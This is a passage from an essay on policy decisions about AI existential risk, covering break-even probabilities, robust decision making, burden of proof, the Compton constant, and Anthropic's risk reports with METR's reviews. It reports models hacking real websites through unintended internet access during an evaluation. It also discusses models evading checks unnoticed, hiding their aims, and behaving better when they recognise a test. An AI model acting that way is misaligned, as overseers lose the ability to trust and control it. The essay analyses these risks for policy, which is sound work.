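The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists express with a number called γ. It also depends on whether the AI improves health:

| Value of extra income | AI only raises growth | AI also halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35.0% | 57.2% |
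| Falls faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Falls faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the last two rows, people soon get most of the benefit money can give them, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If γ is 2 and people believe Hubinger's 10% estimate, they should reject an AI that only makes them richer but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy.

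Jones leaves out some important possibilities, such as delaying the AI until researchers have made it safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds this option and allows for growth from sources other than advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

Jones has also asked how much to spend on reducing the risk if AI is coming anyway. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In Jones (2025), *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of national income a year for ten years if the risk is 1% and spending can remove up to half of it. Under the same assumptions about how well spending works, the best amount is zero if the risk is below roughly 0.3%.

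In a later version, Jones ran the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. When the risk could be anything from 0 to 2%, the average recommended spending was 8.1% of national income, although it was zero in a third of the runs. Raising the top of the range to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. These calculations place no value on future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

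The philosopher Nick Bostrom gets a far higher break-even probability by comparing years of life. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and extend this to about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x is below about 97%

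If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give 33%. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching as soon as the risk falls below 97%, because waiting may make AI safer. When he adds safety research to the model, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the risk starts very high and safety improves slowly. He suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

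Bostrom counts only people who are already alive and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. This choice greatly affects the 97% figure, which is based on counting the end of humanity as no worse than the early deaths of everyone now living. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

These break-even probabilities run from 1.9% to 97% because of different assumptions about what AI could provide and whose lives count, not about how dangerous AI is. Two people who can't agree on p may find that their real dispute is about one of these assumptions. But if a government's range for p extends both above and below its break-even probability, the method gives no answer, and the government may do better to look for other options.

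### Robust decision making

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation challenged colleagues who built computer simulations of combat to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed robust decision making, a way to use such models without trusting their predictions. It tests a plan against many possible futures to find out where the plan fails.

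The first step in this method is to agree on the aims, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. An early study considered a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both or neither, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. In the second step, analysts run every option through many futures. The study used 1,611 futures that all matched the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

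Analysts then search the results for the conditions that make each option fail, and compare the options' strengths and weaknesses. They can work out the break-even probability, which is how probable those conditions would have to be for another option to become preferable. They use the failures to design better options and repeat the process. Combining the tax with the subsidy did well across the widest range of futures and had the smallest maximum regret.

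The best options often change as people learn more. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which uses a related method, is an example. A movable barrier across the Thames, opened in 1984, protects the about 1.25 million people who live on its flood plain. When planners began work in 2002, they didn't know how fast the ice sheets would melt. Their central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 90 centimetres by 2100. Their worst case was initially a rise of 4.2 metres, which they lowered to 2.7 metres after later research.

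The planners risked wasting billions of pounds if they replaced the barrier too early and letting London flood if they replaced it too late. They worked out which measures would be enough at each water level instead of choosing one level to build for. One route begins with raising smaller defences after the water rises 20 to 30 centimetres. At 60 to 70 centimetres, operators would turn the barrier's gates further than its designers intended, and at 80 to 90 centimetres engineers would improve the barrier itself. This route would cope with a rise of about 2.3 metres, but a rise close to 4.2 metres would require a new barrage.

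Planners set each trigger point by taking the water level at which a measure would become necessary and allowing for the time needed to build it. They monitor ten indicators, including sea level and the height of storm surges. If the water rises faster than expected, they bring the decisions forward. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes this as a framework for switching between pathways as climate projections change.

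The plan held up well because all its routes start with the same steps and don't diverge until the water has risen by more than 50 centimetres, which planners expected around 2050. Using the worst case changed which long-term option looked best, but the first step was still to improve the existing defences. That was worthwhile in every scenario and left all the routes open.

### Applications to AI policy

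A measure can be worthwhile across the whole range for AI too. Suppose that better security at AI companies costs 0.1 in the units of the earlier example and reduces p by a fifth. Continuing with this measure has an expected value of 9.9 − 808p, which is higher than the value of continuing without it when p is above about 0.05%. A government whose range for p is 0.1% to 20% should therefore adopt the measure, even if it can't decide whether to slow down as well.

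American policymakers have begun to look for such measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which two members of Congress and outside experts discussed signs that very capable AI was approaching and "no-regrets" actions the government could take to prepare for it. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy.

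RAND has also run exercises in which officials, researchers and executives respond to a crisis involving artificial general intelligence. Girven reports that RAND's team ran 52 sessions in a year, using nine scenarios, to prepare people rather than predict events. The exercises test plans against several futures, but they do so through discussion, and nine scenarios are far fewer than 1,611.

A fuller application would need a model that calculates the consequences of assumptions about AI. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends using several models and working with the people affected, so nobody has to believe that any one model is correct. But the models still have to include the ways a plan could fail. On the Thames, planners knew that the danger was high water and could measure it. If the models leave out the way people would actually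 lose control of AI, running more simulations won't reveal it.

### Who sets the range?

People who disagree about p will also disagree about the range, and maxmin expected utility gives whoever sets the top of the range a great deal of influence over the decision. In the earlier example, a government with nine advisers who all say 0.5% would continue. If it added a tenth who said 20%, and included every adviser's estimate in its range, it would slow down. Nobody can justify 20% as the exact top of the range any better than they could justify a single estimate.

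The obvious remedy, leaving out estimates that aren't credible, requires a judgement about probability. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would apply a rule like maximin only to realistic threats, but Sunstein points out that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already given it some probability.

A better reply is that the government rarely needs an exact upper limit for the range. In the example, it only has to decide whether to take a p above 0.8% seriously, and lowering the limit from 20% to 15% wouldn't change that decision. Analysts can also publish the break-even probability without a range, which leaves the judgement to officials who have to answer for it. This doesn't help much when people disagree about whether the risk is 0.5% or 2%.

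### Choices made one after another

Ranges can also lead people to make a series of choices that they would reject as a whole. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that rational people must therefore have precise probabilities. Suppose someone knows nothing about how a coin is weighted and can accept or refuse two bets, one after the other. The first loses £10 on heads and wins £15 on tails. The second wins £15 on heads and loses £10 on tails. The expected value of each bet on its own could be as low as −£10, so a person who follows maxmin expected utility refuses both, even though accepting both would guarantee a profit of £5.

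Chandler replied that at least one way of deciding with ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga later acknowledged that one kind of rule does forbid refusing both bets, but that rule gives strange advice in other cases. Philosophers have proposed other rules since. In *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, Bradley shows that three of them have trouble justifying a preference for known odds that stays consistent over time, and concludes that the search for an adequate rule isn't over.

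New information can also cause trouble. Suppose the government in the earlier example puts p at exactly 0.5% and plans to continue, but first tests the newest AI system. Some advisers think good behaviour would show the system is safe and bad behaviour would raise p to 1%. Others think good behaviour would raise p to 1%, because a system that behaves well has probably learned to hide its aims, whereas developers would catch and fix one that misbehaved openly. Both groups think good and bad behaviour are equally likely.

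Whatever the test shows, one group will now say zero and the other 1%. With that range, maxmin expected utility tells the government to slow down. The government could have foreseen this, and by the standards it held before the test it would have done better not to run it. Philosophers call the widening of a range after new evidence "dilation". Defenders of ranges reply that no adviser has been unreasonable, and that the original 0.5% hid a real disagreement about what the test means. That is a fair description of the advisers, but a rule that can make a government avoid safety tests is a poor guide for AI policy. (Minimax regret would still have told it to continue, because the midpoint is still 0.5%.)

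A government can avoid some of these problems by choosing a plan for the whole sequence of decisions. Someone who considers Elga's two bets together will accept both. The Thames planners did something similar when they decided in advance which measurements would trigger which actions. But a later government can abandon the plan, perhaps for the same reasons the plan was meant to guard against.

### When the range is too wide to help

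A cautious person might recommend an option only if it is better at every point in the range. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, neither continuing nor slowing passes that test. Philosophers call a more general version of this problem "cluelessness". The long-term effects of an action may be so large and hard to foresee that we can't say whether it is better or worse than the alternative.

AI policy has this problem because people disagree about what a restriction would do, as well as how large the risk is. The earlier example simply assumed that slowing halves p. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely, and adding that possibility changes the recommendations, even though the range for p remains 0.1% to 20%:

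| Possible effect of slowing | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves p | Slow | Slow |
| Anything from halving p to no effect | Continue | Slow |
| Anything from halving p to raising it by half | Continue | Continue |

In the second row, slowing might achieve nothing, and the government would then pay for it and still face the same 20% risk. The lowest expected value of slowing is therefore −195.2, slightly below the −192 for continuing. Maxmin expected utility thus rejects a precaution that could halve the risk of catastrophe because it might waste 4. Minimax regret handles this case better because it compares that small waste with the much larger possible loss from continuing. In the third row, the possible losses are similar in size, and minimax regret only narrowly favors continuing.

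Some defenders of ranges see the lack of a recommendation as an advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people who can't compare two options should be able to say so, and that being undecided is different from thinking the options equally good. This may be right about belief, but a government that does nothing has chosen to let AI companies continue.

Evidence can help, as long as the range isn't completely open. If someone's range for p is 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence never narrows it, because some members of the imaginary committee are already certain and won't change their minds. The usual reply is that nobody is that ignorant. A person with a range of 0.1% to 20% can learn a good deal. For example, an observation ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would change the range to about 1% to 71%. That range is much wider, but all of it is above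 the break-even probability of 0.8%, so slowing is the better choice throughout if it does halve p. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would lower the top of the original range only to 2.4%, so the government would need considerably more of it before continuing became the better choice throughout.

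## The case for putting the burden of proof on one side

When a government's range for the risk extends above and below the break-even probability, the government still has to choose a policy while people argue. Courts handle a similar problem by deciding in advance who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A criminal court that can't tell whether the defendant is guilty must acquit, because the prosecution has the burden of proof. Some people would put the burden on AI developers to show that their systems are safe. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, would let development continue unless someone can show that it is dangerous.

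### How much evidence is enough?

Anyone who acts without complete proof takes an epistemic risk, the risk of accepting and acting on a wrong belief or estimate. Philosophers of science have studied this mostly through the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner gave the best-known version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that the strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

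The same reasoning gives a standard for releasing an AI system. Suppose the system is dangerous with probability p, releasing a dangerous system costs H, and holding back a safe one costs D. Release makes sense only if the expected cost of wrongly releasing is lower than the expected cost of wrongly waiting:

p × H < (1 − p) × D, which means p < D ÷ (D + H)

If H is 1,000 and D is 10, p has to be below the break-even probability of about 1%. If H is only 20, p can be as high as 33%. Nobody can apply this threshold exactly without a figure for p, but it shows why the same test results could be good enough for a spam filter and far too weak for a system that might escape human control.

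The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject claims, because they can report a probability and let officials weigh the consequences. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the evidence supports that figure. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas added that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a 1978 study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical. Other pathologists re-examined its liver slides in 1980 and 1990, and each group counted a different number of tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous. Researchers who read records of an AI system's behaviour also have borderline cases, such as a false statement that could be a lie or a mistake.

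People who think a needless delay would be very harmful can use Rudner's argument just as well as people who fear extinction, so it doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof for AI.

### Making developers prove safety

The precautionary principle comes in weaker and stronger versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage, but they did not specify who has to prove what. Scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 went further and said that the people who propose a risky activity should have the burden of proof.

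American drug companies have worked under a rule like this since 1938, when Congress required them to give regulators evidence of safety before selling a new drug. There is a good case for treating AI the same way. The developer knows more about its system than anyone else and profits from it, while people who never agreed to the risk would share the harm. But AI companies have no accepted equivalent of a clinical trial to test whether people could control a system more capable than they are. Until one exists, a strict demand for proof amounts to a ban, which some supporters of the rule would be content with.

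In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected to the strong version of the precautionary principle because regulation creates risks too. If AI could speed up the search for new medicines, some people would die because a government delayed the AI. A rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would forbid both building the AI and stopping it, so it would give no guidance.

Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for catastrophes. When the worst outcome is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a probability, they may take special measures to prevent it, much as maximin recommends. They must also consider what the measures cost and who will pay, choose the cheapest ones that work, and check that the measures don't create comparable dangers.

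An existential catastrophe from AI is bad enough to qualify under Sunstein's principle, and nobody has a trusted probability for it. The conditions about what a precaution sacrifices and what new dangers it creates are harder to meet. Better security at AI companies probably meets them, but a worldwide halt might not if it meant giving up very large gains in health or if less careful developers carried on in secret. The principle therefore puts a heavier burden on developers for some measures than for others.

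### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants AI companies to meet the burden of proof with a calculation. In 2025 he and three of his students proposed that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that it isn't enough for companies to say they feel good about the risk. He hoped that if several companies calculated the number and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for international safety rules.

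The name comes from Arthur Compton, a physicist who directed part of the American project to build the atomic bomb. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which would cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon found errors in the reasoning and concluded that this would not happen.

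The physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. They found that the loss was larger at every temperature, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. The first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues wrote up the calculation in a report the following year, but they called for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiments.

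The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculation had come out slightly below that. Bethe later insisted that there had never been any chance of ignition. The physicists' method compares two quantities of energy and doesn't produce a probability, so three in a million is better understood as the risk Compton was willing to accept. Rudner had wondered in his 1953 article how sure the bomb's designers had wanted to be. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, a risk of three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths.

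A good calculation can also leave something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as 6 million tonnes of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that the more common form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

A company calculating a Compton constant for AI would have to assume much more than the physicists did. The physicists could compare energy gained with energy lost, but the company has no similar comparison that would rule out an escape by every possible system. It would have to specify which systems it will build, what counts as losing control, and how many chances to escape the systems will have. Tegmark and his students used games in which weaker AI systems supervise much stronger ones. Supervision succeeded between about 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game, and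 Tegmark estimated the Compton constant at about 90%. That estimate depends on the assumption that a real AI trying to evade its developers would resemble a player in one of these games.

Testing the system directly doesn't avoid the problem. If a system does nothing dangerous in n independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous actions is below about 3 ÷ n. A company would therefore need a million tests without a dangerous action to show that the rate is below Compton's three in a million. Even at that rate, a system that carried out a billion tasks could do something dangerous 3,000 times. The tests would also have to be a fair sample of real use, and they aren't if the system can recognise a test and behave better in it.

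Tegmark's proposal would still make companies write down assumptions that outsiders could challenge. But governments shouldn't treat the resulting probability as they might treat the 1945 calculation, which other physicists could check against known physical laws.

### Continuing by default

The economist Tyler Cowen draws the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance. In 2023 he wrote that nobody knew at the start what changes the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. People went ahead with the earlier technologies, and he thinks they should "take the plunge" again. He considers extinction one distant possibility among many. He thinks people who think hard about AI become so worried because destruction is easier than creation, which makes it easier to describe how everything could end than how a society would adapt.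 He also thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future.

In his Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

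Alexander considers several ways to repair the argument. One is that the chance may be low because very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone. But that again depends on the reference class. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, but Alexander counters that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. Another is that extinction may be improbable because it is only one of a hundred things that could happen. The aliens might want to trade, study us or convert us to their religion, but inventing more such stories doesn't make the starship any safer. A third is that people should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this to early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, though nobody had yet done the studies.

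Even Cowen's preferred comparison gives a higher risk than he might expect. If something has not happened in n attempts, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it happens on the next one at 1 ÷ (n + 2). After a hundred harmless inventions, the rule gives about a 1% chance that the next one will be catastrophic, which is above the break-even probability of 0.8% in the earlier example of a government deciding whether to slow AI down. The rule is crude, and most of those inventions could never have killed everyone, so their record is weak evidence about one that might.

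Alexander doesn't answer Cowen's point about pessimism, which may well be right about some people who spend years on the subject. It also isn't a fallacy to have a default. Cowen could say that technology has made people much better off, so anyone who wants to stop it should have the burden of proof. That default worked because people could usually recover from their mistakes. After much of London burned down in 1666, for example, Parliament required new houses to be made of brick or stone. Cowen's default is reasonable for AI accidents that people could recover from. For an accident that nobody could recover from, he would need a reason other than uncertainty to think it very improbable. Uncertainty isn't a reason to think the accident is likely either. Alexander's estimate at the time, a 33% chance of extinction from AI, was a separate opinion.

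### Predicting the outcome without the path

Soares and Yudkowsky agree with Cowen that nobody can foresee how events will unfold, but they think the outcome is predictable anyway. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can say where each molecule will go. Similarly, an amateur will lose to a top chess program, although only someone who played as well as the program could predict its moves. On this view, a sceptic who asks exactly how AI would kill everyone is asking for something the prediction doesn't require.

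Soares and Yudkowsky also helped to write *The Problem*, a shorter statement of the case, in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at human ability. In the game of Go, AI went from never beating the best professionals to never losing to them within a year. Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligent AI to pursue goals, and they expect those goals to be wrong because developers don't know how to instil the right ones. They conclude that if researchers build such a system with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They think governments can prevent this, but only with drastic measures.

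The ice and chess examples show that this kind of prediction is possible, but both have better support than a prediction about superintelligence. Physicists have a theory that explains why ice melts, and chess programs have played millions of games. A chess program's aim is also known, because programmers chose it, whereas much of the disagreement about a future AI is over what its aims would be.

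Critics have concentrated on the steps about goals. Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that AI systems might pursue goals much less single-mindedly than the case assumes, and that they might learn human values well enough, just as image generators learned to draw convincing faces although nobody could write down exactly what a face looks like. Grace also asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to companies, which pursue goals and can do far more than any individual but have not wiped out humanity. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that companies are made up of people, who need food and air.

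How much these objections matter depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a critic persuades us that it is only 50% likely that AI will far surpass humans, 50% likely that its goals will then be wrong, and 50% likely that this will be fatal. Multiplied together, these give a 12.5% chance of extinction, far below the near-certainty in the book's title. That is still more than enough to justify a burdensome precaution if extinction is as bad as most people think. Soares and Yudkowsky therefore need a much weaker argument to show that developers shouldn't go ahead yet than the very strong one needed to show that everyone will die.

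Gowers took this more modest position in October 2026. In January 2025 he had recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which remains unreleased. His main objection then was that an AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill us. One answer is that a chess program beats people without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. Gowers now calls his arguments from that time "layer-1", meaning the ones that first come to mind and have well-known answers. He read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and found it better than he expected.

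The book did not convert Gowers to their near-certainty. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view, but he thinks people who dismiss the risk should know the standard answers to their objections and have a reply to them. He also admits that he had avoided the subject for fear of what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without trying to prevent it. Cowen worries that thinking about AI makes people too pessimistic, but Gowers's experience suggests that some people stay calm by not thinking about it.

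### What "low" means in Anthropic's risk reports

AI companies already have to decide whether they have enough evidence to continue, and Anthropic publishes some of its reasoning, with its conclusions given in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misalignment (an AI acting on aims its developers did not intend) to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave nearly the same rating. The company raised the rating to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

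Anthropic uses "catastrophic" to cover a fundamental destabilisation of global systems as well as existential threats. The AI's contribution can be indirect. In February Anthropic was mainly concerned that a model used inside a company or government could secretly tamper with code or safety research and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It gave priority to tampering that could raise the likelihood by half or more, for example from 10% to 15%.

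The August rating covers only models that existed by 15 July, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Hubinger could accept the rating and still put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, because his figure includes systems nobody has built yet.

In the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides misalignment into kinds. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that nobody would prevent. Anthropic then judges these factors in words:

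| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would people prevent a catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in a wide range of situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations only | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Verbal ratings can't be multiplied until they are turned into numbers, and different readers will choose different numbers. In the second row, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and expect people to fail to prevent 30% of the harm, which gives 0.3%. Another might choose 10% and 50%, which gives 5%. Anthropic's choice of the word "low" also reflects how much it trusts its own argument. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's separate claims implied a very low risk, but that it chose "low" because it had become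 less certain.

Most of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around checks on their behaviour unnoticed. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing their thoughts down and at disguising what they were doing. Anthropic has found no serious plots. This is reassuring if the claim is right, because Anthropic would probably have noticed one, but it means little otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may be better at hiding things, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

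Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. During one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the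 public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's training. Evidence based on limited abilities gets weaker as models improve. In February, Anthropic wrote that the harm would be very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, but highly plausible if models did such work with as little supervision as senior staff. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%.

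METR had also been divided about a different danger, that AI could speed up research faster than people can manage. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. The company had used a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR drew reassurance from its own tests and from the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field of research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

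A government could use METR's October review to justify opposite decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof. Critics have not shown that Anthropic's models are dangerous, so the company can continue if the burden is on them. But if the burden is on Anthropic, it has not met it, even though METR's reviewers think the company is probably right that its models are safe. At present Anthropic largely decides for itself how much evidence is enough. In February it concluded that its work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

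Putting the burden on developers would also require someone independent to see their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders could clearly disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks regulators can't develop safety standards while they must rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

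## The case for building risk models of AI

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s had a problem much like the one AI researchers have now. People feared a meltdown that would kill thousands, but no commercial reactor had ever had one, so the engineers couldn't estimate the probability from past meltdowns. Instead, they broke the disaster into smaller events, such as the failure of a pump, that had happened often enough to count. Some researchers want to break down an AI catastrophe in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep p(doom) out of policy because nobody has a sound method for calculating it, but these researchers would rather develop one.

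### Event trees and fault trees

In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers write down a sequence of events that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each event and the harm at the end, and repeat this for the other sequences they can think of. An event tree starts with one mishap and follows what could happen next, with a branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

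Suppose a cooling pipe at a reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking in any year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If it breaks, emergency cooling should stop the fuel from melting. If that fails too, the containment building should keep the radioactive material inside. The emergency cooling has two pumps, and either one is enough. Each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that both lose power. A fault tree for the cooling gives:

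Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Cooling fails: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000) × (1 − 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1/1,000

Analysts multiply the probabilities when an accident needs all of the failures. When any one of them is enough, they work out the chance that none happens and subtract it from 1. If the containment building leaks in one meltdown out of ten, the event tree has three endings:

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
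| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Not needed | No meltdown | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Meltdown, but no release | About 1 in 1 million |
| Fails | Leaks | Release of radioactive material | About 1 in 9 million |

The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of pump failures come from something that disables both pumps at once, such as a flood or a repair crew making the same mistake on both. Losing both pumps then becomes about 11 times as likely, and a release nearly twice as likely. Engineers call these shared failures common-cause failures. An analyst who overlooks them will underestimate the risk, however good the data on single pumps are.

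The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first full-scale assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen. After fierce criticism of the study, the NRC asked a group chaired by Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they thought the error ranges were, in the words of the NRC's summary, "greatly understated". When an interviewer on *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* asked Lewis whether this meant that the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were, he replied, "That's exactly right." *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study by Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study had most likely put the risk 12 times too high, but it also found the error ranges too small, by a factor of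 13.

In January 1979 the NRC said it did not regard the study's figure for the overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International. But the NRC (1979) supported wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen's team had identified key weaknesses that led to the accident. Probabilistic risk assessment now plays a major role in the NRC's regulation. The study's critics were right about the overall figure, but the study was still useful for finding where reactors were weak.

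### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

AI companies mostly test what their systems can do, such as find flaws in software. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a score on such a test is only an input to a risk estimate. The harm a system causes also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and what happens next.

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published a method for using AI models' test scores to estimate the harm they could cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

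The first step is to choose scenarios. Standard lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations. The researchers removed implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and chose nine to represent the rest, from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

In the second step, they divide each scenario into parameters, which are quantities that experts can estimate:

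Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The analysts further divide the chance that an attack succeeds into the chances of completing each stage, such as getting into a network and running malicious software there. Using more stages makes each estimate easier, but the analysts may then miss routes of attack that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall judgement.

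The third step is to estimate the baseline, the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Much of the evidence comes from incident reports and past cases. To check their reviewers, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

For the fourth step, they chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indicators of what AI can do. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of tasks involving flaws in real software.

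The fifth step connects the benchmarks to the parameters. The researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely it is that a criminal group could write a certain type of malicious software using an AI that can reliably do that task but nothing harder. Experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty shows how the parameter changes as AI improves.

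In the sixth step, a computer combines the experts' answers, which are given as ranges. It picks a value from each range, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damage. Each run uses only one expert's answers, which avoids the mixing that lowered Bates's estimate.

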